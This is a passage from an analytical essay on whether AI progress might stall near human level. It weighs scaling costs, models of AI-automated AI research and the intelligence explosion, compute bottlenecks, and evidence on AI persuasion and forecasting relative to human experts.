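where L is the loss, C is the computation and k is a constant. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times as much computation, or about a million times. Lowering it by 10% takes 8.2 times as much, and lowering it by another 10% takes 8.2 times as much again. Equal steps therefore need inputs that multiply. A later DeepMind study found that the cost rises even faster than this.

In Ord's account, better algorithms lower k, so reaching a given loss might take only a third of the computation it took a year before, but the next 10% reduction in loss still takes 8.2 times as much computation as the last.

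He calls such returns extremely poor, and by the usual standards of computer science they are, but inputs that multiply every year can still produce steady progress. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. If each point requires the same multiple of effective compute, the index would rise by about 9 points a year if spending stopped growing. This estimate is rough because the index may also depend on things that effective compute leaves out. A rise of 9 points a year would still be faster than the 6 points a year that Epoch AI gives for models without reasoning training.

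Loss is also a poor measure of what a model is worth. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much computation as the model before it, and people found each one far more useful. Ord agrees that income might grow much faster than technical quality. As long as each system earns enough to pay for the next, developers can keep scaling until they run out of power, chips or data.

### Ord's case for a slowdown after 2027

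Ord nevertheless expects scaling to matter less. Developers can use more computation in three main ways. They can train a model on more text, give it more reinforcement learning, or let it think for longer when someone uses it. They are running short of good text to train on. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains recently, but from a very small starting point. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking.

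He bases this partly on a chart that OpenAI published with o1. On a school mathematics competition, 100 times as much thinking raised the model's accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. But developers pay for longer thinking every time somebody uses the model, whereas they pay for training once.

In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord thought reinforcement learning could grow about a hundredfold before it became too expensive. He expected a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+", with scaling perhaps half as important to AI progress as it has been since 2020. He did not rule out new kinds of scaling replacing the old ones. He also doubted OpenAI's claim that more computation brings in proportionally more revenue. Both had tripled each year, but he thought it more likely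 that rising revenue let the company buy more computation.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch also considers the evidence on reinforcement learning thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis, and in smaller experiments a newer training method improved more than twice as steeply as an older one.

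Falling prices show that an ability soon becomes affordable once a model has it, but not that the next ability will arrive on time, which Ord doubts. Epoch adds that very small models may never acquire good general skills, and that benchmarks may make cheap models look better than they are.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gives a better estimate of costs because it looks at the newest models. On tasks that these models complete half the time, they cost about 3% as much as a person, and this percentage has not risen as the models have improved. The cost of using them has grown mainly because they take on longer tasks, for which people would also charge more.

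Epoch's index showed no slowdown in early November 2026, but this is little evidence against Ord's forecast, which covers later years. If he is right, AI will take longer to cross the human range, but he gives no reason why it should stop within that range.

### The brain's power use

A person runs on about 100 watts, including physical activity. *If Anyone Builds It* takes this as proof that nothing fundamental prevents a general intelligence from running on as little power as a large light bulb. A gigawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million people.

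Physics sets a minimum amount of energy for any computation, but the brain shows that this minimum does not rule out human-level thought at 100 watts. So if AI stalled at human level for lack of electricity, the cause would be the way people build computers and train models.

The brain shows that an efficient design exists but not how to make one, so it is weaker evidence about how soon engineers can do better. If chip efficiency grew 40% a year, chips would take about twenty years to become a thousand times more efficient. If algorithms also cut the computation needed to a third each year, the same saving would take about five years. We also can't infer from the brain how much power a mind well above human level would need. But the brain suggests that today's methods are wasteful, and Ord himself thinks someone may discover a way of learning that gets much more out of existing data centres.

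### When money could stop AI at human level

Limits on chips, power and money take effect at a certain date or level of spending. What AI can do by then depends on how well developers have used the resources they bought. AI is in the human range now and growth in spending must slow within several years, so a slowdown will quite likely begin while AI is still in that range, but a slowdown alone would not produce a plateau.

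The only real link between money and human level is that income depends on what AI can do. Suppose systems become good enough to help with most jobs but not reliable enough to take over whole ones. Employers would keep their staff and pay only modestly for AI. Investors would then lose patience, and nobody would fund the next system, even if it could have done the whole jobs. AI's poor results on freelance projects show that this could happen, though the rapid growth in AI revenue is evidence against it.

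Developers could also fail to profit from very useful systems. If the price of a given ability falls to a fifth or a tenth within a year, the company that paid to develop it has little time to earn the money back. The cost of running the systems is a smaller worry. At 3% of the cost of a human worker, they could become thirty times as expensive and still cost less.

Even then, the delay would probably be short. If chips and algorithms kept improving at their present rates, a training run that investors refused to fund at $100 billion would cost about $1.1 billion three years later. A lack of money could hold AI at human level for a decade only if those improvements nearly stopped as well.

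## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI speeds it up

Chips and algorithms improve because people do research on them, and research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. If it got hard enough, AI could stall near human level even with plenty of funding. But at roughly human level, AI can do the work of AI researchers. From then on, better AI means more research effort, and further progress depends on whether that effort grows faster than the difficulty.

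The relevant standard here is a good AI researcher, who is far better at this work than the median person. Such people are scarce. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total.

A single company could then have a very large research staff. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated that the computing power used to train a leading system at that time could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expected millions within a few years. The first copies might be inefficient, though. If a system needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies do the work of only a few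 thousand experts.

### How much harder research gets

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They found that keeping it going took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern, usually less extreme, in farming, medicine and other fields.

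To see what this implies for AI, we need a model of how progress depends on effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of algorithms and R the research effort that goes into them. The growth rate of A is then

g = θ · R^λ / A^β,

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at the same time. It is usually below 1 because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly research gets harder. If β is 1, the same team improves algorithms at half the percentage rate once they are twice as efficient.

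With a fixed number of human researchers, research effort R stays the same while efficiency A rises, so efficiency grows more slowly. Keeping growth steady requires a growing number of researchers, and each doubling of research effort then produces λ/β doublings of efficiency, a ratio called the returns to research, r.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R therefore rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). As algorithms improve, growth speeds up if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and slows toward zero if r is below 1. In this model, machines able to design better machines set off an intelligence explosion only if r is above 1, whereas I. J. Good thought they would "unquestionably" do so.

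Research can get much harder and still have high returns. The number of chip researchers grew 18-fold over about four decades, or roughly 7% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 41% a year. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistors. Eth and Davidson get similar figures from research spending, about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They warn that these may be too high, because factories also improve through practice. Chip research got harder every year, but it would have accelerated if chips had been able to do it themselves.

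### Three runs of the model

The table shows how long each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes if AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes four months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Second doubling | 2.8 months | 4 months | 8 months |
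| Third doubling | 2 months | 4 months | 16 months |
| Fourth doubling | 1.4 months | 4 months | 32 months |
| All four | 10 months | 16 months | 60 months |

With r at 1, algorithms become about 33,000 times as efficient in five years. With r at 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 14 months, which is impossible in reality. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to turn such growth into an S-curve long before it becomes infinite, but they say that nobody knows where those frictions begin for AI research.

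If r is 0.5, efficiency rises by the same amount every month. It quadruples in the first year, but grows by only 23% in the fifth and 11% in the tenth. By the earlier rough guess, crossing the human range in Go requires a thousandfold increase in effective compute. That would take more than 300 years at this pace, and people living through it would reasonably call it a plateau.

But the chips would have to stay fixed for all that time. Even if spending on chips stopped growing, better hardware would still increase computing power by a factor of about 1.5 a year. AI research effort then grows both because there is more computing power and because better algorithms let each unit of it run more researchers. In the long run, algorithms improve at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of computing power, with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. If r is 0.5, the two grow equally fast, so effective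 compute grows 2.25-fold a year and a thousandfold increase takes eight and a half years. If r is 0.25, the same increase takes about thirteen years.

Fading growth therefore comes close to a plateau only if computing power also stops growing, or if hardware research stops producing improvements. Hardware research has needed about 7% more researchers each year to keep up its pace, a modest increase for a workforce of AI systems. Eth and Davidson also point out that a fading loop can be fast at first. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, AI software improves about thirtyfold in the first year without any new chips.

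### Estimates for AI software

To estimate r for software, Eth and Davidson compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. The most relevant data come from Epoch AI's study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed to train a system to a given level of performance halved about every nine months. Epoch measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject, and its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its preliminary work on language models suggested a value at least as high.

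Other kinds of software give a wide spread:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is the crudest. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by 7%, the approximate growth in American programming jobs and computing degrees.

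Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. They think r could be up to twice as high because developers also improve systems after the main training, for example by giving them tools. It might double again because the data mostly measure falls in the computing power needed for existing abilities and miss new ones. This gives a range of 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers got more computing power for experiments every year, and AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would not. They put the probability of an intelligence explosion from software alone at 30–60%, assuming that AI can do all AI research, the hardware stays fixed and society does not intervene.

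Each of these adjustments is large enough to turn fading growth into acceleration or the reverse, and each rests mostly on judgement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but warns that the data are limited and the models simple. The data cannot settle whether r is above or below 1. A plateau would need r to be close to zero, and the data are better evidence against that.

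Training time is a separate obstacle, since the largest training runs take months however clever the researchers are. But developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs would take less than 20 months in total. At 75%, the total would stay under eight months. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

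### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an intelligence explosion. Growth that keeps accelerating until machines are far beyond humans is an extraordinary claim, he argues, and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He gives four further reasons for doubt:

- Good ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues showed.
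- A process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, so improving most of AI research may achieve little.
- Physics and the supply of resources set limits.
- Better inputs buy less than proportional gains in intelligence. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only about linear gains in chess, Go and weather forecasting.

Thorstad's point about ideas is correct but incomplete, since the outcome depends on r and not just on whether research gets harder. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give a more general reply in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Better software helps hardware research, better hardware helps software research, and the extra income pays for more of both, so several feedback loops can together overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, which they call simple, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does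 all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. They also find that bottlenecks do not change the result if automation advances fast enough, but much of Thorstad's doubt is about whether it will.

Although the linear gains are a good reason to doubt an explosion, they give little reason to expect a plateau. Chess programs improved roughly linearly for decades, beat the reigning world champion in 1997 and kept improving at a similar rate. Thorstad argues against runaway growth, and even if he is right on every point, AI could still pass steadily through the human range.

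The same applies to Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, which expects friction to weaken the loop. The essay predicts that "more loss and repetition shows up" as developers put more agents and computing power on one problem, which corresponds to a low λ in the growth model. It expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, but still predicts momentous changes within a few years.

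### Experiments as a bottleneck

The runs above leave out the chips that researchers need for experiments, and a million AI researchers with a thousand chips might not achieve much. The question is how far extra thought can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics,

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

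Here K is the computing power available for research, L is the researchers' labour, F is the resulting effective research effort, and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Suppose the weights are equal, computing power stays fixed, and AI makes the research workforce a million times larger. Effective effort then rises about 250,000-fold if σ is 2, but less than doubles if σ is 0.5. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, software alone can produce an explosion only if research gets easier as algorithms improve, a condition they find implausible.

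One estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose between computation and staff from 2014 to 2024. As computation became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies used much more of it per employee. This looks like strong substitution of computation for researchers, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

That estimate treats a unit of computation as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. But if researchers must test ideas on models almost as large as the best ones, each experiment now needs far more computation. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate based on the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they calculated by dividing research computation by the computation used for training. The best models grew faster than computation got cheaper, so each of these experiments became more expensive relative to pay. Yet the companies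 spent a growing share of their research budgets on them, as people do when something they can't replace gets more expensive. The second estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Both use 27 yearly observations from four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had so little information about research computation that they assumed it was always a third of training computation. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computation for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs.

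Eth and Davidson suggest ways around a shortage of experiments. Better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI researchers could also look for mistakes before an experiment starts, and stop it as soon as the result is clear. A single thousandfold saving would raise the limit on research effort but not remove it, so the savings would have to keep growing to sustain an acceleration.

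Even if researchers and experiments cannot substitute for each other at all, progress would continue, keeping pace with the computing power available for experiments, which grows every year. Human researchers have always worked under this constraint and have still made algorithms about three times as efficient each year.

### Tasks that still need people

AI can also speed up most of the research process but leave people as the slowest part. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now writes code faster than people at Anthropic can review it. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go five times as fast. If AI did 95%, research would go twenty times as fast. In either case, making AI faster would not speed up research any further.

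*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes greater efficiency, which lets the same chips do more of the research that AI can already do, from greater capability, which shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If a system can't choose a promising research question, running a million copies of it won't help with that task. The bottleneck created by such tasks weakens as AI approaches the level of a good researcher. It might therefore cause a stall below human level in research, but it gives little reason to expect one after that.

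### What companies reported in 2026

Most figures on how much AI already contributes to AI research come from AI companies. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

The share of work that AI leads can rise much faster than the pace of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This estimate is also the company's own, though it does less to advertise its product.

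OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this counts how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The agents' help is also uneven, since they did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the software to run a finished model.

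Cunningham and colleagues collect several other figures. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computation used by AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic tested how well its models choose the next step in a research project. In April, its Mythos Preview model chose better than the human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a wider survey put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. People may be poor judges of how much AI helps them. An influential 2025 study that measured the effect on experienced programmers found that AI tools slowed them down.

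### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to estimate whether AI is already close to accelerating its own progress. They measure ability with Epoch's Capabilities Index and multiply three numbers:

1. The returns to research, r. They use 1, since algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
2. The gain in research effort from one more point on the index. This is the number they know least about.
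3. The gain in ability from better algorithms. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of about 2.7 to raise the index by 6.5 points.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in computing power or the human workforce. For that to happen, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15% (1/6.5). Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

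The loop looks strongest under the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI probably added little. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point, or about 60% of the strength the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. If AI has made Anthropic's research as a whole less than twice as fast, the gain is at most about 4% per point, which is less than a third of the strength needed.

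Both figures are averages over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest data points may be more informative than the early ones. Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, call the calibration very loose. They list many possible bottlenecks but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. No measurement shows that the loop will keep getting stronger, either.

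### When harder research could hold AI at human level

A loop below the threshold still adds to progress, so a plateau needs something stronger than diminishing returns. Returns could fall to almost nothing if algorithms were nearly as good as they can be. Eth and Davidson give a reason to doubt that this will happen near human level. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by age thirty, while developers in early 2025 were using close to 10²⁶ to train the largest models. If people can learn what they know with a hundredth of the computation, there should be better algorithms left to find.

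A more serious possibility is that better algorithms work only with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, C = min(A, T) · T, where C is ability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Better algorithms help only until A equals T, so if developers stopped adding computing power, ability would eventually stop rising, however many AI researchers they had. Some evidence supports a milder version. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. This may be because researchers looked for methods that suited the growing models their employers were building. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for different ones.

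Rising research difficulty could hold AI at human level for many years only if computing power also nearly stopped growing. If computing power keeps growing, harder research would lengthen AI's passage through the human range, perhaps by a decade or more.

The slowdown might also widen the gap between work that AI can check quickly and work that it can't. Cunningham and colleagues think AI's progress could speed up on the first kind, which includes improving algorithms, without AI getting much better at the second.

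## How much room there is above human performance

Better algorithms and more computing power would matter little if AI near human level had almost no room to improve. Some people expect this because they think no mind could be much better than a human one. Others think people already do many important tasks about as well as they can be done. The two claims need different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

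### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that can be explained. A computer that can perform a small set of basic operations can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks something similar is true of people, so a machine could think faster and remember more than we do, but could not understand anything that we never could.

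The fact about computers is well supported. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) describes the physical Church–Turing thesis, which he credits to Deutsch. It holds that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can compute anything that any physical process can. If so, a clerk with unlimited time and paper could work out anything a future machine could compute. The step from computing to explaining is less secure, since a clerk can follow every instruction in a program without understanding what it does.

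But unlimited time is a big assumption. If a chess program examines a million positions a second, a person checking one position a minute would need almost two years to match one second of its work. Fox acknowledges that machines can reduce the work a problem takes, as quantum computers do when they factor large numbers.

More memory can also make a mind better in practice. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, first written in 2016, cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations rarely involve more than about three causes and six steps. A mind that could keep track of three hundred causes would notice interactions that people miss. People could perhaps follow its reasoning afterwards, one piece at a time, but they probably wouldn't have found it themselves.

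Even if Deutsch is right that every person is a universal explainer, people differ enormously in what they discover, so his view doesn't imply that there is little room above the best human.

Human slowness might even be an advantage. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can communicate so little information at a time. Machines with fast connections might never need such models, and so never learn to build them. This could cause something like the abstraction barrier. But designers could restrict what a machine takes in during training if that turned out to help, whereas people cannot speed up their nerves.

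### Kelly's doubts about a single scale

The technology writer Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, rejects the idea of a ladder of intelligence with superintelligence on a rung above humans. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't make it smarter than a person. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also expects a mind that does everything to do each thing less well than a specialist. He points out that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

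He is right that there is no single scale, but AI can exceed people without one. A system that programs, diagnoses illness and plans projects better than the best people is superhuman at all three, whether or not those abilities can be combined into one score. Trade-offs are strictest when total resources are fixed, as they roughly are for a brain. Developers can ease them by making a system larger or by letting a general system use specialised programs, such as a chess engine.

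Kelly also asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He argues that every physical quantity has a limit, so intelligence probably has one too. But a limit can be far above human performance, as the speed of light is more than 20 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter.

MIRI's point about the birth canal suggests that the brain's limits have little to do with thinking as such. Sotala adds that the brain uses a lot of energy, that wiring takes up a growing share of the brain as it gets larger, and that the channels carrying signals in and out of cells are unreliable. None of these limits applies to a data centre, so, as Chalmers argued, it would be surprising if humans were at the maximum.

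Some evidence also suggests that extra intelligence is still useful at the top of the human range. Sotala describes a fifty-year American study of people who had scored exceptionally well on ability tests when young. About 1% of the general population holds a patent. Among the top 1% in ability, the figure was 3.8% for the lowest quarter and 7.5% for the highest, and it was 19% for people who had scored in the top one in 10,000. Schooling, ambition and choice of career also affect who gets a patent, but the figures show no levelling off.

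### Headroom in different tasks

How far AI could surpass people at a task depends on the task's headroom, the distance between the best human performance and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has no headroom. It has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so a child can learn never to lose, and even a far more intelligent opponent could do no better than draw against that child. Chess also has fixed rules and no hidden information, but it has so many positions that even world champions play far from perfectly, and engines now beat them easily.

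Headroom can also be tiny because a task is mostly luck. Skill doesn't help anyone predict a fair lottery. In other tasks, people's judgments define success. If the task is to predict which of two jokes an audience will call funnier, disagreement within the audience limits how well anyone can do. Most work falls between these extremes.

Even a little room for improvement on each step can add up to a lot over a long task. An expert who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, while a system that is right 99.9% of the time will do so about 90% of the time.

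### The case that most tasks are unlike chess

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology" comparable to electricity or the internet, think few real tasks leave as much room above human performance as chess does. On a podcast by EFF, a digital rights group, Narayanan said that people who expect superintelligence soon tend to treat most tasks as if they were like chess. "We don't think most tasks are like that," he added.

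In 2025 he and Kapoor named two tasks at which they thought people were already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that much of the error in these tasks comes from chance or from the people involved, and that greater intelligence can't remove it.

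The journalist Timothy Lee made a related argument in late 2023, in the Understanding AI article *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after reading 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 would not give her a superhuman understanding, because they mostly repeat what she already knows. He suspects that AI will likewise plateau around human level on many tasks once it has learned what people know. To go further, it would have to experiment, as Thomas Edison did when he tried 1,600 materials for a light bulb filament.

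Reading does stop helping the student, but she then begins to do research. AI can do research too, as its recent results in mathematics show. In most other fields, the need for experiments would slow progress rather than stop it. Understanding AI itself grants that AI may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks.

One of Lee's readers objected that chess is less special than he thinks. No computer can search the whole game either, so chess programs rely on rough judgements about which positions are good, much as people do in ordinary life. AI has also learned to play games with hidden information, such as StarCraft, better than almost anyone. But in these games, as in Go, an AI can easily practise many times and get a definite result, which it can't do when running a company.

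### Persuasion

Researchers at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested one of the two tasks in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that chatted with AI about something non-political.

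| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was reliably above the AI's average.

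In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years asked participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, while AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

AI won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Groups that made more factual claims per conversation were more persuasive, and the number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims did.

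So there was room to improve on the best human persuaders, but the room was in how much they could say in a few minutes. Each of the debaters' messages may have been close to the limit of how persuasive a message can be, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The rules also prevented people from pasting in prepared text, which a real campaign could do. And Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing an opinion about policy doesn't test that, and giving away a few pence hardly does.

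Most of the effect also faded within five to ten months of the conversations. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

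### Forecasting

We can measure headroom more exactly in forecasting, where the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, Sotala uses the version 2(p − x)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 70%, and its average score is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Greater intelligence can't improve on that without more information. But suppose a forecaster discovers a clue that divides such events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance and one with a 45% chance. The best average score then falls to about 0.30, because what looks like pure chance to forecasters without the clue is partly predictable to the one who has it.

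In forecasting, ordinary experts turned out to be well short of the limit. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts predicted distant events no better than attentive newspaper readers, and Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the task was impossible. Tetlock's later tournaments mostly concerned events less than a year away. The best amateurs, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 in their first year, while other participants scored 0.37 (lower is better). According to Sotala, superforecasters also predicted events 300 days ahead better than the others did 100 days ahead.

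AI caught up with skilled forecasters during 2026. In February Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting contests, said its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters on the institute's own test. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the difference was too small to detect.

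On 5 September, for the first time, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, competing against hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It adds that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and that the questions covered only about the next four months.

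As in persuasion, AI's main advantage in forecasting is how much it can do in a short time. *Telling the Future*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, describes a system that read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. AI seems weaker at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts said they thought top superforecasters were still better at these.

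Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports one developer's claim that his system turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Such stories are weak evidence, because a few of the many people who bet will always be very lucky. Hindustan Times reports that another company had gained 6% since June on an initial $100,000.

*ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, treats their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already wrong or soon to be. This is premature for forecasting. AI has matched the best people and won a contest, but nobody has shown that it is far ahead of a good team with ordinary software. If AI stays level with superforecasters for several years while it improves at other things, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about forecasting, but AI forecasters have not been good for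 long enough to tell.

### What complexity and chaos rule out

Some limits apply to every mind, human or machine. No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, and no signal can travel faster than light. These limits put a ceiling on what any mind can do, but they don't establish how far that ceiling is above human performance.

Other limits concern how long it takes to compute an answer. Suppose a delivery company wants the shortest route through several towns, and its method takes twice as long with each added town. A computer a million times faster could then handle only 20 more towns in the same time. If the disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis announced this year hold up, the time needed to solve some hard problems grows more slowly with their size than researchers had assumed. Genewein and colleagues also point out that such limits often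 describe the worst case, and that approximate answers are often good enough. Route-planning software finds nearly the shortest route through thousands of towns, which no person could do by hand.

Chaos limits prediction in a similar way. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every T days, a forecast remains useful for

t = T · log₂(E/e)

days, where e is the error in the first measurement and E is the largest error that the forecast can tolerate. If T is one day, making the measurement a thousand times more precise adds only about ten days. The weather is harder still, because errors in its smallest features grow fastest, and Hindustan Times reports that forecasts become random about 15 days ahead.

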